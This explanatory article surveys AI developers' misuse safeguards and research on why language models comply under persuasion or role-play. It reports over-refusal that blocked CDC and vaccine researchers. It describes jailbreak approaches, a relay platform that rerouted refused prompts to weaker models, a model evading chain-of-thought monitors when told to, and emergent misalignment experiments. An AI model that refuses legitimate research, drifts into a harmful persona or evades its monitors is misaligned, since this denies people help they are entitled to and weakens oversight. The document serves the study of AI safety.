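The evidence on robustness is encouraging but limited. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. The same number of attempts would have found about four high-risk vulnerabilities at the older system's rate and about two at the two-stage system's rate. With counts this low, chance could account for much of the difference. Participants in the bounty programme also found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but outside experts did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

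Google has had similar results with probes designed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. Some probes average their scores over the whole prompt, so one harmful passage in a long document hardly changes the result. One of the team's remedies was to use the highest-scoring tokens instead of averaging.

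They also paired the probe with a full language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The system lets a request through if the probe's score is very low, flags it if the score is very high, and uses Gemini only for scores in between. This combination made fewer errors than Gemini alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars were wide. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) also pairs probes with more expensive checks, using Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Kramár and colleagues report that their techniques did not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence.

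### Illustration: three layers and one disguise

If three layers each miss 10% of harmful requests, as in the earlier example, and their errors are independent, 0.1% of harmful requests get past all three.

Now suppose some harmful requests use a disguise that fools all three layers, while errors on the rest are still independent. Each layer still misses 10% overall. The table shows the results for 10,000 harmful requests.

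| Requests with the shared disguise | Requests that get past all three layers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 107 | 1.1% |
| 500 | 501 | 5.0% |
| 990 | 990 | 9.9% |

When three layers of checks each miss 10% of harmful requests, their combined protection depends on whether they miss the same ones. If only one harmful request in a hundred uses a disguise that gets past all three, more than ten times as many get through as when the layers miss requests independently. If nearly every miss is due to the disguise, three layers are hardly better than one. A developer who tested each layer separately would find a 10% miss rate in all these cases and would not notice the difference.

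The share of disguised requests is also likely to grow, because people who find a working jailbreak can pass it on. This is one reason Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks.

A new layer is most useful if it makes different mistakes from the existing ones. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on exchanges from their red-teaming, the probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with one classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers, and used less computation. All of them were trained on the same kind of examples, so the advantage probably comes from the probe using activations instead of text. The probe's and classifier's errors are still not completely independent, although the calculation for the first row assumes they are.

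### Patterns across conversations, and bans

A filter that examines one exchange can miss a harmful project that a user has divided into harmless-looking tasks. In *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, Leong (2026) reports that Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says people rarely ask a model outright to build a biological weapon. Klein says the danger comes from a series of small, specialised pieces of help.

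Developers therefore also look for patterns across a user's conversations. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (2026), published shortly before it released GPT-6 Astra, that its monitoring now covers more context for high-risk users. Because Astra is also stricter with those users, it might answer a question about computer security on one account and refuse the same question on another.

Even with a longer record to study, a company may be unable to tell what a user intends. McPhillips (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, reports that Anthropic looked at 30 days of activity and found about 35 research efforts that might be cause for concern. The company could not be certain whether the people involved meant harm. Those in its five published case studies were working scientists.

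Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* describes one of these cases, in which a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on bird flu. Anthropic's classifiers kept the researcher away from its more capable models, and the weaker ones helped mainly with data analysis and study design. Anthropic judged that this help made only a limited difference. Restricting an account to weaker models lets a developer act on a suspicion without banning the user.

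In another case, in May 2026, a classifier blocked a request involving a grant application for research that could make a virus spread more easily. Anthropic then found that the user was reaching Claude through an intermediary platform that bypassed regional restrictions and sent any prompt Claude rejected to models with looser safeguards. Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the relay networks, but the operator returned under new identities.

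Bans are fairly common in other areas. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and the company's own investigators had found the accounts.

A ban can't take back an answer the user already has. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, relaying Wall Street Journal reporting, describes users who received step-by-step guidance before OpenAI suspended their accounts. But bans interrupt continuing projects, and investigations can improve the earlier checks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says the company used what it learned from each case to strengthen its safeguards.

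### Protections that depend on age

Some replies are acceptable for adults but not for children, hence OpenAI's stricter rules on role-play with teenagers.

These rules only help if the service knows which users are teenagers. Users can easily enter a false date of birth. A service could estimate age from how someone uses it, but the estimate will sometimes be wrong. Teenagers mistaken for adults lose the protection, and adults mistaken for teenagers lose access to legitimate material. Checking identity documents would reduce both errors, but users would have to give up some privacy.

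### Illustration: 100 harmful exchanges in 10 million

Harmful requests are rare, so even a very accurate filter can produce mostly false alarms. If a service handles 10 million exchanges and 100 are harmful, a filter that detects 95% of harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless ones would flag 95 harmful exchanges and about 5,000 harmless ones.

- It catches 95 of the 100 harmful exchanges and misses 5.
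- It wrongly flags 0.05% of the other 9,999,900, or about 5,000.

About one in 54 of the flags is correct, so a flag by itself is poor evidence that a user has done anything wrong. That is a good reason to check the context before closing an account, but at five minutes per flag, reviewing the whole set would take about 425 hours.

The number of harmful exchanges is invented. The two rates are close to published figures for Anthropic's classifiers, but the 95% comes from the 2025 version and the 0.05% from the 2026 version. The 0.05% is the share of all traffic that the system flagged, so it may include some requests that were harmful. With a false-alarm rate of 0.38%, the same service would wrongly flag about 38,000 exchanges.

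### Who bears the cost

False alarms affect some chatbot users more than others. Sharma and colleagues found that their filter's effect on refusals was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. A virologist may trigger these filters repeatedly, while someone who asks for recipes and travel advice may never trigger one. Even when the average rate is 0.05%, the rate can be much higher for people whose work most resembles the forbidden topics.

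The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* reports that Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, who were working with information about pathogens during a hantavirus outbreak. The article does not give the number of requests that Claude blocked or the effect on the CDC's work.

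Individual users describe similar experiences. In *Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk*, a discussion on the technology forum Hacker News, one user reported that Claude answered questions about the virus but that the system flagged the chat once the questions turned to developing a vaccine. In *When AI safety blocks vaccine research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a researcher describes trying to design a vaccine against Lassa fever after a call from the Nigerian government. The researcher consulted ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, and concluded that safeguards against biological harm can also hold back work to prevent disease. These personal accounts are unverified and can't show how often the problem occurs, but they fit the pattern in the developers' own tests.

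Anthropic tolerates "some over-refusal out of an abundance of caution", said Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at the company, according to Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*. OpenAI executives seem to have worried more about over-refusal. The Decoder reports that they told staff the models should not refuse too often, so as not to block health researchers.

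People who defend computer systems have much the same difficulty as the health researchers. To fix a security flaw, they may need to know how an attacker would exploit it, so their questions can closely resemble an attacker's. Kramár and colleagues call cyber misuse a particularly hard area for this reason. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI warned that its safety checks could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work. It expected the checks to interfere more at launch than it ultimately wanted.

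OpenAI said its checks might also interrupt work unrelated to security, or tasks that an agent carries out over a long period. If its monitor for unauthorised actions pauses a task in ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task that a developer runs through OpenAI's programming interface stops.

### Tiered access

Developers' main response is to give the public a model with strict safeguards and vetted users one that will do more. OpenAI planned to open Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities first to a small group of testers and then, through a programme called Daybreak Blue, to more people doing defensive work. Anthropic first released its Mythos model only to selected companies so that they could secure important software, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access*. Anthropic's programmes for adjusted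 safeguards in cybersecurity and the life sciences follow the same approach.

A good argument for vetting users is that it gives the company information a classifier doesn't have. A classifier has only the text, and a vaccine researcher and someone who wants to cause an outbreak may ask about a virus in identical words. With vetting, the company can be stricter with everyone else while obstructing less legitimate research. Leong reports that Claude Fable 5 rejects dual-use biology questions entirely, which would be much harder to justify if qualified researchers had no other route.

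But vetting depends on reliable identities, and the operator who returned to Claude after a ban easily found new ones. A company may also find it easier to approve a large institution than a small laboratory or an independent researcher. In the Hacker News discussion, one user joked that help with hantavirus vaccines would soon require a premium version of Claude reserved for big drug companies. Approval also takes time. If it took weeks, it would have been little use to the CDC researchers unless they had applied before the outbreak.

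## How do the safeguards of the major US developers differ?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI all train their models to refuse some requests. They differ more in what checks they add, which users can get a less restricted model, and how much they publish. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival*, and xAI now also uses the name SpaceXAI.

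The table compares the major US developers' safeguards on recent models. Meta's column covers only Llama 4, a 2025 model that people can download and run themselves, so it may not describe Meta's newer products.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | xAI | Meta (Llama 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained behaviour | Safe completions; refusal of plainly malicious requests | Judgement guided by a constitution, with some hard limits | Built-in safety training; customers can add instructions | Refusal where a request shows clear intent to cause severe harm | Refusal training, which users can undo |
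| Filters | Classifiers on text and internal activity | Classifiers on text and internal activity | Some fixed, some adjustable by business customers | Input and topic filters in some products | Left to whoever runs the model |
| Monitoring | Automated detection and human review | Automated detection and investigators | Automated scanning and manual checks | Monitoring for new jailbreaks | None by Meta on copies run elsewhere |
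| Access tiers | Daybreak programmes for security work | Mythos for verified organisations, Fable for everyone | Early access for cyber defenders | None described for Grok 4.6 | None once someone has a copy |
| Published tests | Safe completions, jailbreaks, users under 18 | Harmless responses, over-refusals, classifier trials | Safety summaries in model cards | Refusals, jailbreaks, self-harm | A brief model card |
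| Not disclosed | How it flags high-risk accounts (missing from its launch posts) | Trials on harms other than weapons (missing from its two classifier papers) | Some details in newer cards, which refer to older ones | Which products have the extra filters | Detailed results; experts criticised the card |

### Which harms get the strictest treatment

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI take particular care over cyberattacks and over chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They also link their safeguards to what a model can do, since a weak model can't help an attacker much.

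OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, has a "Critical" level for cyber capability. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at this level. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) similarly commits the company to identifying the capabilities that could pose severe risks and checking whether its models have them. Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 5 cyber safeguards similar to those on Opus 4.7 and 4.8 because Sonnet 5 is much less capable at cyber tasks than Mythos 5.

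Two models from the same company may therefore treat the same question differently. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on its earlier models. These safeguards also interfere with harmless work, so users of ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex can retry a prompt on a less capable model. That model may be good enough for fixing an ordinary bug, but it doesn't give an attacker the stronger model's abilities. xAI says in its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) that it never silently switches users to another model.

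xAI's stated starting point is narrower than Anthropic's. In xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), it describes a "basic refusal policy" of declining requests that show clear intent to commit crimes that risk severe harm to others. Many dual-use questions show no intent at all, so a model that followed only this policy could answer them. Claude is supposed to consider everyone who might send the same message, which could lead it to refuse even when the user seems innocent.

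Grok is stricter in biology than the basic policy suggests. xAI tested Grok 4.6, without the safeguards it uses in its products, on its most severe category of dual-use biology questions, which the company describes as non-malicious. The model refused 90.7% of them, up from 83.3% for Grok 4.5.

A newer model isn't always harder to jailbreak. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, less resistant to jailbreaks in some respects. The company then adjusted which high-risk requests the model refuses, which thezvi says partly fixed the problem.

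### Who gets a less restricted model

OpenAI has since tightened the tiered access described above. For the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra, it planned to reduce cybersecurity refusals only for a small group of users with separate approval, under a programme called Daybreak Red. thezvi quotes the company as saying that it still monitors approved users and restricts the highest-risk help they can get.

According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same model as its Claude Fable 5.2, but with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Anyone can use Fable, while Mythos is for organisations that pass a verification programme and for some of Anthropic's business customers.

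Anthropic says its public model Fable 5.2 blocks about 55% fewer legitimate requests than Fable 5.1, which should help researchers who don't have special access. That figure doesn't show whether the new version also lets more harmful requests through.

TecAdmin reports that Google let people working in cyber defence try Gemini 4 Carbon in late October 2026, before its general release on November 10. This gave them time to find and fix flaws before attackers had the same model.

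Google also lets business customers change some of the safeguards in products they build on Gemini. Google Cloud's *Safety (Responsible AI)* lists filters that customers can't configure and content filters whose thresholds they can set for common types of harm. Customers can also use Gemini as a filter for cases that need more context. The same Gemini model may therefore behave quite differently in two companies' apps, since a crime-fiction service might choose looser settings than a homework helper.

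Grok's safeguards depend on the product. xAI says it adds filters for severe harms on "some deployment surfaces" but doesn't list those surfaces. Grok 4.6 is available through xAI's programming interface, the coding tool Cursor, add-ins for Microsoft Office and several outside services, and users can't tell from xAI's description which filters apply to them.

### Sexual and violent content

Companies disagree much more about erotica than about weapons. OpenAI allows erotica and gore in a suitable context, while Anthropic and Google generally ban explicit sexual content. OpenAI planned an adult mode for ChatGPT but postponed it.

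xAI has gone furthest in offering sexual content as a product feature. Common Sense Media (2026), a US non-profit that reviews media and technology for families, found that Grok's companion characters engage in uncensored erotic role-play. The app rewards continued use with relationship levels and special clothing, and sends notifications inviting users to resume sexual scenarios. Even companions designed for teenagers became less safe in long conversations, eventually replying to teen accounts with explicit content in the voices of adult companions.

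The companion for adults is behaving as designed, but similar behaviour also reaches teenagers. This failure is different from a jailbreak. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra applies its limits for users under 18 more consistently than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it tests safe completions for this age group separately.

Grok also has a "spicy" mode. SpaceX listed such modes as a risk to investors when it prepared to go public, according to Edser in PC Gamer. In January 2026, California's attorney general opened an investigation into xAI over sexual images that Grok had made by digitally undressing people.

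xAI's results for Grok 4.6 don't settle these concerns. The company reports that the model complied with none of the harmful requests in its child-safety tests. But it gives no results for companions or for sexual content involving adults, and it launched Grok 4.6 without adding it to its website, mobile apps or X.

The evidence on self-harm has a similar limitation. Common Sense Media found that Grok directed users to help only after the most explicit mentions of self-harm. In xAI's later test, a model fails if it refuses without directing the user to help, and Grok 4.6 failed 0.84% of the time. The low failure rate may reflect an improvement or the difference between xAI's test conversations and real use of the app.

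### Grok in July 2025

xAI blamed Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025 on new instructions to the bot, including the one about not worrying about giving offence. Instructions like these take effect as soon as the bot receives them. Changing a model's trained behaviour takes another round of training, which gives a company more opportunity to test the result before release.

Elon Musk, who runs xAI, gave a different explanation. According to Edser, Musk said that Grok was too eager to please and that users had manipulated it with their prompts. Both explanations could be true, because an instruction to be less careful about giving offence could make a bot easier to push into offensive replies, and users on X would quickly discover this.

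In an earlier incident, Grok had also repeatedly brought up South African racial politics. xAI blamed an unauthorised change that directed the bot to give a specific response on a political topic. The two incidents show that a developer needs to control who can edit a system prompt and to test changes before they go live. Otherwise, test results for the old prompt may be a poor guide to how the product behaves with the new one.

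xAI released Grok 4 the same month without a system card, the safety report that major developers usually publish with a new model, as reported by Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. Outsiders had some other evidence about the model. In Microsoft's *Grok 4*, a catalogue page for customers, Microsoft reported that its own tests found a higher risk of harmful content than with the other models it evaluated and offered directly. Grok 4 also scored lower on safety and jailbreak tests.

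### How much each company publishes

xAI now publishes considerably more. Its results for Grok 4.6 include some that got worse. On its standard set of jailbreaks, the model's compliance rate fell from 0.73% for Grok 4.5 to 0.04%. On StrongREJECT, a public test set, the rate rose from 1.5% to 3.9%. Reporting either result alone would give a misleading picture of the change.

xAI also compared Grok with rivals on harmful and dual-use cybersecurity requests. Grok 4.6 complied with 6.9% of them, while the rates for three OpenAI and Anthropic models ranged from about 23% to 36%. The highest was for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model whose cyber safeguards OpenAI described as much stricter than before. Since xAI wrote the test and decided which requests a model should refuse, a rival could score badly by following its own, looser rules on dual-use work.

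For the same reason, Grok's 0.04% on general jailbreaks and GPT-6 Astra's 8.5% on cyber jailbreaks don't show which model is safer. The companies used different attacks and rules. OpenAI says it is working with others in the industry on a common system for rating jailbreaks, which would make comparisons easier.

OpenAI publishes the widest range of material. Its system card for GPT-6 Astra covers jailbreaks in single messages and over several turns, mental-health conversations with simulated users, and evaluations by outside groups. Its *Deployment safety* page also lists addenda for later updates and smaller models. The company reports some unfavourable findings too, including that Astra sometimes evaded the monitors that examine its chain of thought when instructed to do so. Those monitors are one of the layers of guardrails around the model.

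Anthropic's system cards sometimes describe weaknesses that a percentage would not show. For example, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 sometimes gave longer and more detailed replies than desirable in conversations about harm reduction (making a dangerous activity less dangerous).

Google publishes cards for many models, including small ones, but readers may need to consult several for complete information. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* says the company is still working to improve jailbreak resistance, and refers readers to the card for Gemini 3.6 Flash for more on limitations and acceptable use. In 2025, a Google spokesperson told Fortune that the company would release a fuller safety report once per model family. Fortune also reported that Meta's Llama 4 card was about as brief as Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and that AI safety experts had criticised both.

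### Models that anyone can download

An open-weight model's developer releases its parameters, also called weights, for others to download. A user can then run the model on a private computer without sending requests to the developer, so the filters, monitoring and account bans that run on the developer's servers no longer apply. Of the six steps a request goes through in a commercial chatbot, only the model's trained response remains, along with any checks the new operator adds.

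Users can also train the model further, including on examples that teach it to stop refusing. Even well-meant changes can have side effects. Fortune cites a critic's warning that fine-tuned models, those given extra training for a particular job, can behave very differently from the originals. If someone discovers a jailbreak, the developer can release a safer version but can't replace the copies people already have.

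Meta instead offers its Llama Guard models, classifiers that operators can run themselves to check prompts and replies. OpenAI has released similar models, described in its *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard*. An operator gives one of these models a written policy and some content, and the model classifies the content under that policy. A school and a crime-fiction website could use the same model with different policies.

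OpenAI doesn't recommend using these safeguard models as chatbots, but it tested them in that role because it can't stop people from using an open model that way.

Such tools are useful to an operator who wants a safe product, but they don't stop someone who wants harmful output, since that person can choose not to use them. Any remaining protection has to come from the model's training, including what the developer excluded from the training data, and from the limits of the model's abilities.

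### What the law requires

Developers write their own usage policies and choose most of their own safeguards, but a California law requires the largest AI companies to follow their own safety and cybersecurity policies. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, SB 53, in September 2025, as Drew reports in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*. To show why the law matters, Drew cites xAI, which published a safety policy that August and, according to company documents, violated it soon afterwards by releasing the coding model Grok Code Fast 1. A legal duty gives companies a stronger reason to follow their policies, but it may also encourage them to promise less, because vague commitments are harder to break than specific ones.

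## Why would learning from human writing make a model open to persuasion?

A language model will sometimes comply with a request it would otherwise refuse because the user claims expertise, flatters it or gives it a character to play. Researchers have proposed several explanations, which differ mainly in the stage of training where the weakness arises. It may come from pretraining, in which a model processes many examples of people giving in to one another and learns to write in the voices of different characters. Or it may come from post-training, if human raters reward agreeable replies or if the safety examples cover too few situations. Human writing itself is the main cause only if the weakness comes from pretraining.

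### Imitated social patterns

Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) found in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* that classic persuasion tactics made three recent models more likely to help with forbidden requests. They don't know exactly why, but they think the most plausible explanation is the way developers build the models. In human writing, people often defer to experts, return favours, stick to commitments and treat members of their own group more leniently than strangers. A model that learns to predict this writing also learns to predict these responses.

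When a senior surgeon in a novel asks a junior doctor for a patient's chart, the next line is more likely to be "Here you are" than a refusal. A model predicts the novel better if it gives "Here you are" a higher probability, which it can do without feeling respect for surgeons. If a chatbot user claims to be a surgeon, the conversation resembles the scene in the novel, and a cooperative reply becomes more likely.

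The tactics worked on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which suggests a common cause. They also worked when the models reasoned before answering. Meincke and colleagues infer that the susceptibility comes from patterns absorbed in training rather than from the models' reasoning.

This evidence is indirect because the team measured the models' replies, not their training text or internal activity. All three companies also use similar kinds of post-training, which could be the shared cause instead.

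Some of the cues also carry real information. If a user says that university courses commonly cover a topic, that is a reason to think an answer would do little harm, and even a careful person immune to social pressure might take it into account. A model that responds to this cue may be making a reasonable inference from a claim it can't check.

### A model that can play many characters

Pretraining text includes the words of nurses, swindlers, generals and fictional robots, and a model has to predict all of them. Murray Shanahan and colleagues argued in 2023 that role-play is a useful way to understand how language models behave. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), from Anthropic, develops this idea by comparing the model to an author and the chatbot to one of the author's characters. Pretraining teaches the model to write many characters, or personas, and post-training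 makes a helpful assistant the default and refines its traits.

On this view, a persuasive message changes which character the model is writing, so the model's tone and the way it describes itself should change along with its compliance. Under the imitation explanation, the model only needs to have learned a link between a cue and a reply, so these other changes need not occur.

Some odd chatbot behaviour fits the persona explanation well. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, running vending machines, promised a customer it would deliver in person and said it was wearing a blazer and tie. In another test, researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about keeping a secret goal hidden, and the model continued with a plan to make paperclips, a common goal of dangerous machines in stories about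 AI. Marks and colleagues think it very unlikely that anything in post-training encouraged that goal.

### Illustration: three cues and an obliging character

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how several weak cues could change the character. Suppose a model's reply could come from either of two characters, the trained assistant or an obliging character who helps with almost anything. At the start, the odds are 1 to 99 in favour of the obliging one. Each new cue changes the odds as follows:

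new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A cue's likelihood ratio is how many times more often it appears in text with the obliging character than in text with the assistant. Suppose the user claims a relevant job, sets the conversation in a story and mentions that a colleague has already helped, and each of these cues has a ratio of five.

| Cues so far | Odds, obliging character to assistant | Probability of the obliging character |
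|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| One | 5 to 99 | about 5% |
| Two | 25 to 99 | about 20% |
| Three | 125 to 99 | about 56% |

The first cue adds about 4 percentage points and the third adds about 36, although they are equally strong evidence. A developer who tested each cue on its own would see little effect.

To get the chance of a harmful reply, multiply each character's probability by how often that character would comply, and add the results. If the obliging character complies 80% of the time and the assistant 1%, the chance is about 1.8% at the start. After three cues it is:

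0.56 × 0.80 + 0.44 × 0.01 ≈ 0.45, or 45%

A harmful reply then becomes another cue. The obliging character is 80 times as likely as the assistant to have written it, so the odds in that character's favor rise to 10,000 to 99, a probability of 99%. Understanding AI describes the same process with flattery. Once a conversation contains one flattering reply, the model is more likely to produce another, because it predicts each reply from all the text so far.

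These numbers are invented, and the calculation treats the cues as independent. If people who claim a professional title usually also write in a professional tone, the tone adds little information once the title is known.

Marks and colleagues think a strict version of this view, in which post-training only gives the model more evidence about which character is speaking, is too strong. A model that only predicted text would continue a document that begins like instructions for a biological weapon, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 always changed the subject, even though the document was not formatted as a conversation with an assistant. Researchers have also found a few internal features that exist only after post-training, some related to refusal.

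### Personas inside the model

If characters are more than a convenient way to describe a model's replies, they should correspond to something in its activations, the internal numbers that the probes described earlier use. Researchers can look for a trait by having a model act kind and then evil and comparing its activations. BBC Science Focus' *How evil can AI be?* calls the difference a persona vector. Adding this vector to the activations strengthens the trait in the model's replies.

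Marks and colleagues describe work by Chen and others that found such vectors for evil, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and a tendency to make things up. System prompts, examples in the conversation and further training all shifted a model along the same vectors. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that persona vectors form early in pretraining and that these early vectors can still steer the finished chatbot. Post-training mostly changed how strongly the model expressed them.

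In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) compared the default assistant with other roles a model can play. They had three open models, from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost. For each role, they averaged the activations from replies in which the model took on the role. In all three models, these averages differed mainly along one axis, with analysts, reviewers and consultants at one end and bards, ghosts and tricksters at the other. The default assistant was very close to the professional end.

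The researchers then defined a direction in the activations:

assistant axis = average as the default assistant − average across the other roles

They also found a counterpart to the axis in base models. When they pushed base models towards the assistant end, the models wrote more often as therapists and consultants and less often about religious purposes. The assistant therefore seems to build on helpful human characters from pretraining.

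A model's position on the axis affects its safety. Lu and colleagues prompted models to play characters likely to agree to harmful requests. Depending on the model, 65% to 89% of replies were harmful, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when the questions were asked alone. Pushing the activations towards the assistant end lowered the rate considerably. In most cases the models still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer.

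Models can also move along the axis without a jailbreak attempt. In conversations of up to 15 turns with simulated users, the models stayed near the assistant end when helping with code or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

To limit this drift, the researchers set a minimum position on the axis:

new h = h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

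Here h is the list of activations, v is the axis, ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far along the axis the activations are, and τ is the minimum. If v has length one and the minimum is 10, a reading of 7 rises to 10 and a reading of 12 doesn't change. The researchers applied this limit in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. It reduced harmful replies to the role-based jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with no loss on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

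This is good evidence that leaving the assistant persona contributes to harmful compliance, since the replies changed when the researchers directly changed the models' position relative to that persona. But about 40% of the harmful replies remained. Distance from the assistant also isn't always dangerous. An angel and a demon are about equally far from it, but the models gave more harmful replies as the demon. All three models were also smaller than the leading commercial ones and did not reason before answering.

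One result was that a model's position depended mostly on the user's latest message and much less on its position a turn earlier. This fits poorly with the Bayes example, in which evidence builds up over a conversation. In one conversation, Qwen played an information broker involved in insider trading and gave unethical advice. After several ordinary requests for explanations, it moved back to the assistant's range and refused the next harmful request about half the time. A better version of the Bayes example would give recent cues more weight than old ones.

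### When narrow training changes the whole character

In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that a small amount of bad training can affect a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Nadaf (2026) recounts the original experiment in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. After training on 6,000 examples of insecure code, a model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in conversations that had nothing to do with code. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions the team had selected, and 6% of the time on 48 questions the team had fixed in advance. Most of the effect disappeared when the team presented the same code as material for a security course.

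Few if any of the safety researchers surveyed before publication predicted this, according to Understanding AI. The persona explanation accounts for it easily. Someone who secretly puts flaws into a customer's code is probably malicious, so training a model to do so makes it more likely to play malicious characters in general. Writing flawed code to teach a class is not evidence of malice.

OpenAI found more direct signs of a persona when it repeated the experiment. The reasoning of its o3-mini model sometimes included references to a "bad boy persona" before a misaligned answer. OpenAI also identified an internal feature in GPT-4o that researchers could adjust to strengthen or weaken the misaligned behaviour. According to Marks and colleagues, this "toxic persona" feature also responds to quotes from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents.

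Nadaf tested whether such a structure exists before the bad training begins. He had a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model process the same reply twice, once after a description of the speaker as reckless and once after a description of the speaker as cautious. Since the reply was the same, any difference in the activations came from the description. These differences were similar across four unrelated subjects. Removing them from the activations throughout the bad training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model without the bad training made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. Random changes of the same size had neither effect.

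However, removing the persona structure also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the removal may have worked partly by blocking the training. In Nadaf's own version of the insecure-code experiment, models trained on the security-course version gave misaligned answers at least as often as models trained on the insecure code without that context. The contrast found in the original experiment is a large part of the case for the persona explanation, so the failure to reproduce it matters, although misalignment was rare in both of Nadaf's groups.

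In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of these personas in human writing. They first identified features that cause misaligned answers in four open models. Strengthening one of these features in Gemma 3 27B made 62% of its answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after harmful training. They then searched a million web documents for the text that activated the features most strongly. This text included many descriptions of villains, manipulation and domination, some from pages by fans of fictional characters, as well as sarcastic political blogs.

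This seems to connect harmful personas to creative writing, but when Vetter and colleagues trained the models on the human-written documents they had found, the models did not become reliably misaligned. The highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.6%, in a model that was also incoherent about a third of the time. The team then trained the models on questions and answers that a model had written based on the same documents. This produced misaligned answers up to 10.4% of the time, with much less incoherence. The model that reached 10.4% gave misaligned answers about 4% of the time when the questions and answers were based on random documents.

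The subject matter therefore had an effect only when it came as a model-written conversation. The researchers suggest that the training attaches an existing character to the assistant's role, and that conversations do this more efficiently than ordinary web pages. The study can't show that stories about villains created the character. The companies don't disclose their full training data, so the team searched a public collection of similar documents.

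There are other reasons to be cautious about the persona explanation. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) summarises work by Soligo and colleagues, who argue that training produces broad misalignment because the training procedure can find it more easily than a narrow change. This explanation doesn't require the model to infer anything about who would write insecure code. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that activations recorded before the narrow training could predict how misaligned a model's answers would become after it. This suggests that something already in the model guides the change, but it could be a persona or an easy path for training.

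The new character isn't always consistent, either. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, trained a Qwen model on six narrow kinds of bad data. Some of the resulting models behaved harmfully and described themselves as misaligned. Others produced harmful output but identified themselves as aligned AI systems. The persona explanation could fit the second result too, since a villain in a story might lie about himself, but then neither result is strong evidence for it.

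### Raters who reward agreement

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the replies that raters prefer, may also train models to give in. Raters generally like politeness and cooperation, and may also like being told they are right. Meincke and colleagues mention this as a second likely source of the effect they measured.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere found sycophancy in five AI assistants. People sometimes preferred a well-written reply that agreed with them to a correct one, and the reward models that developers train on people's choices sometimes scored such replies higher too. Training a chat model to score well with such a reward model could therefore teach it to agree too often.

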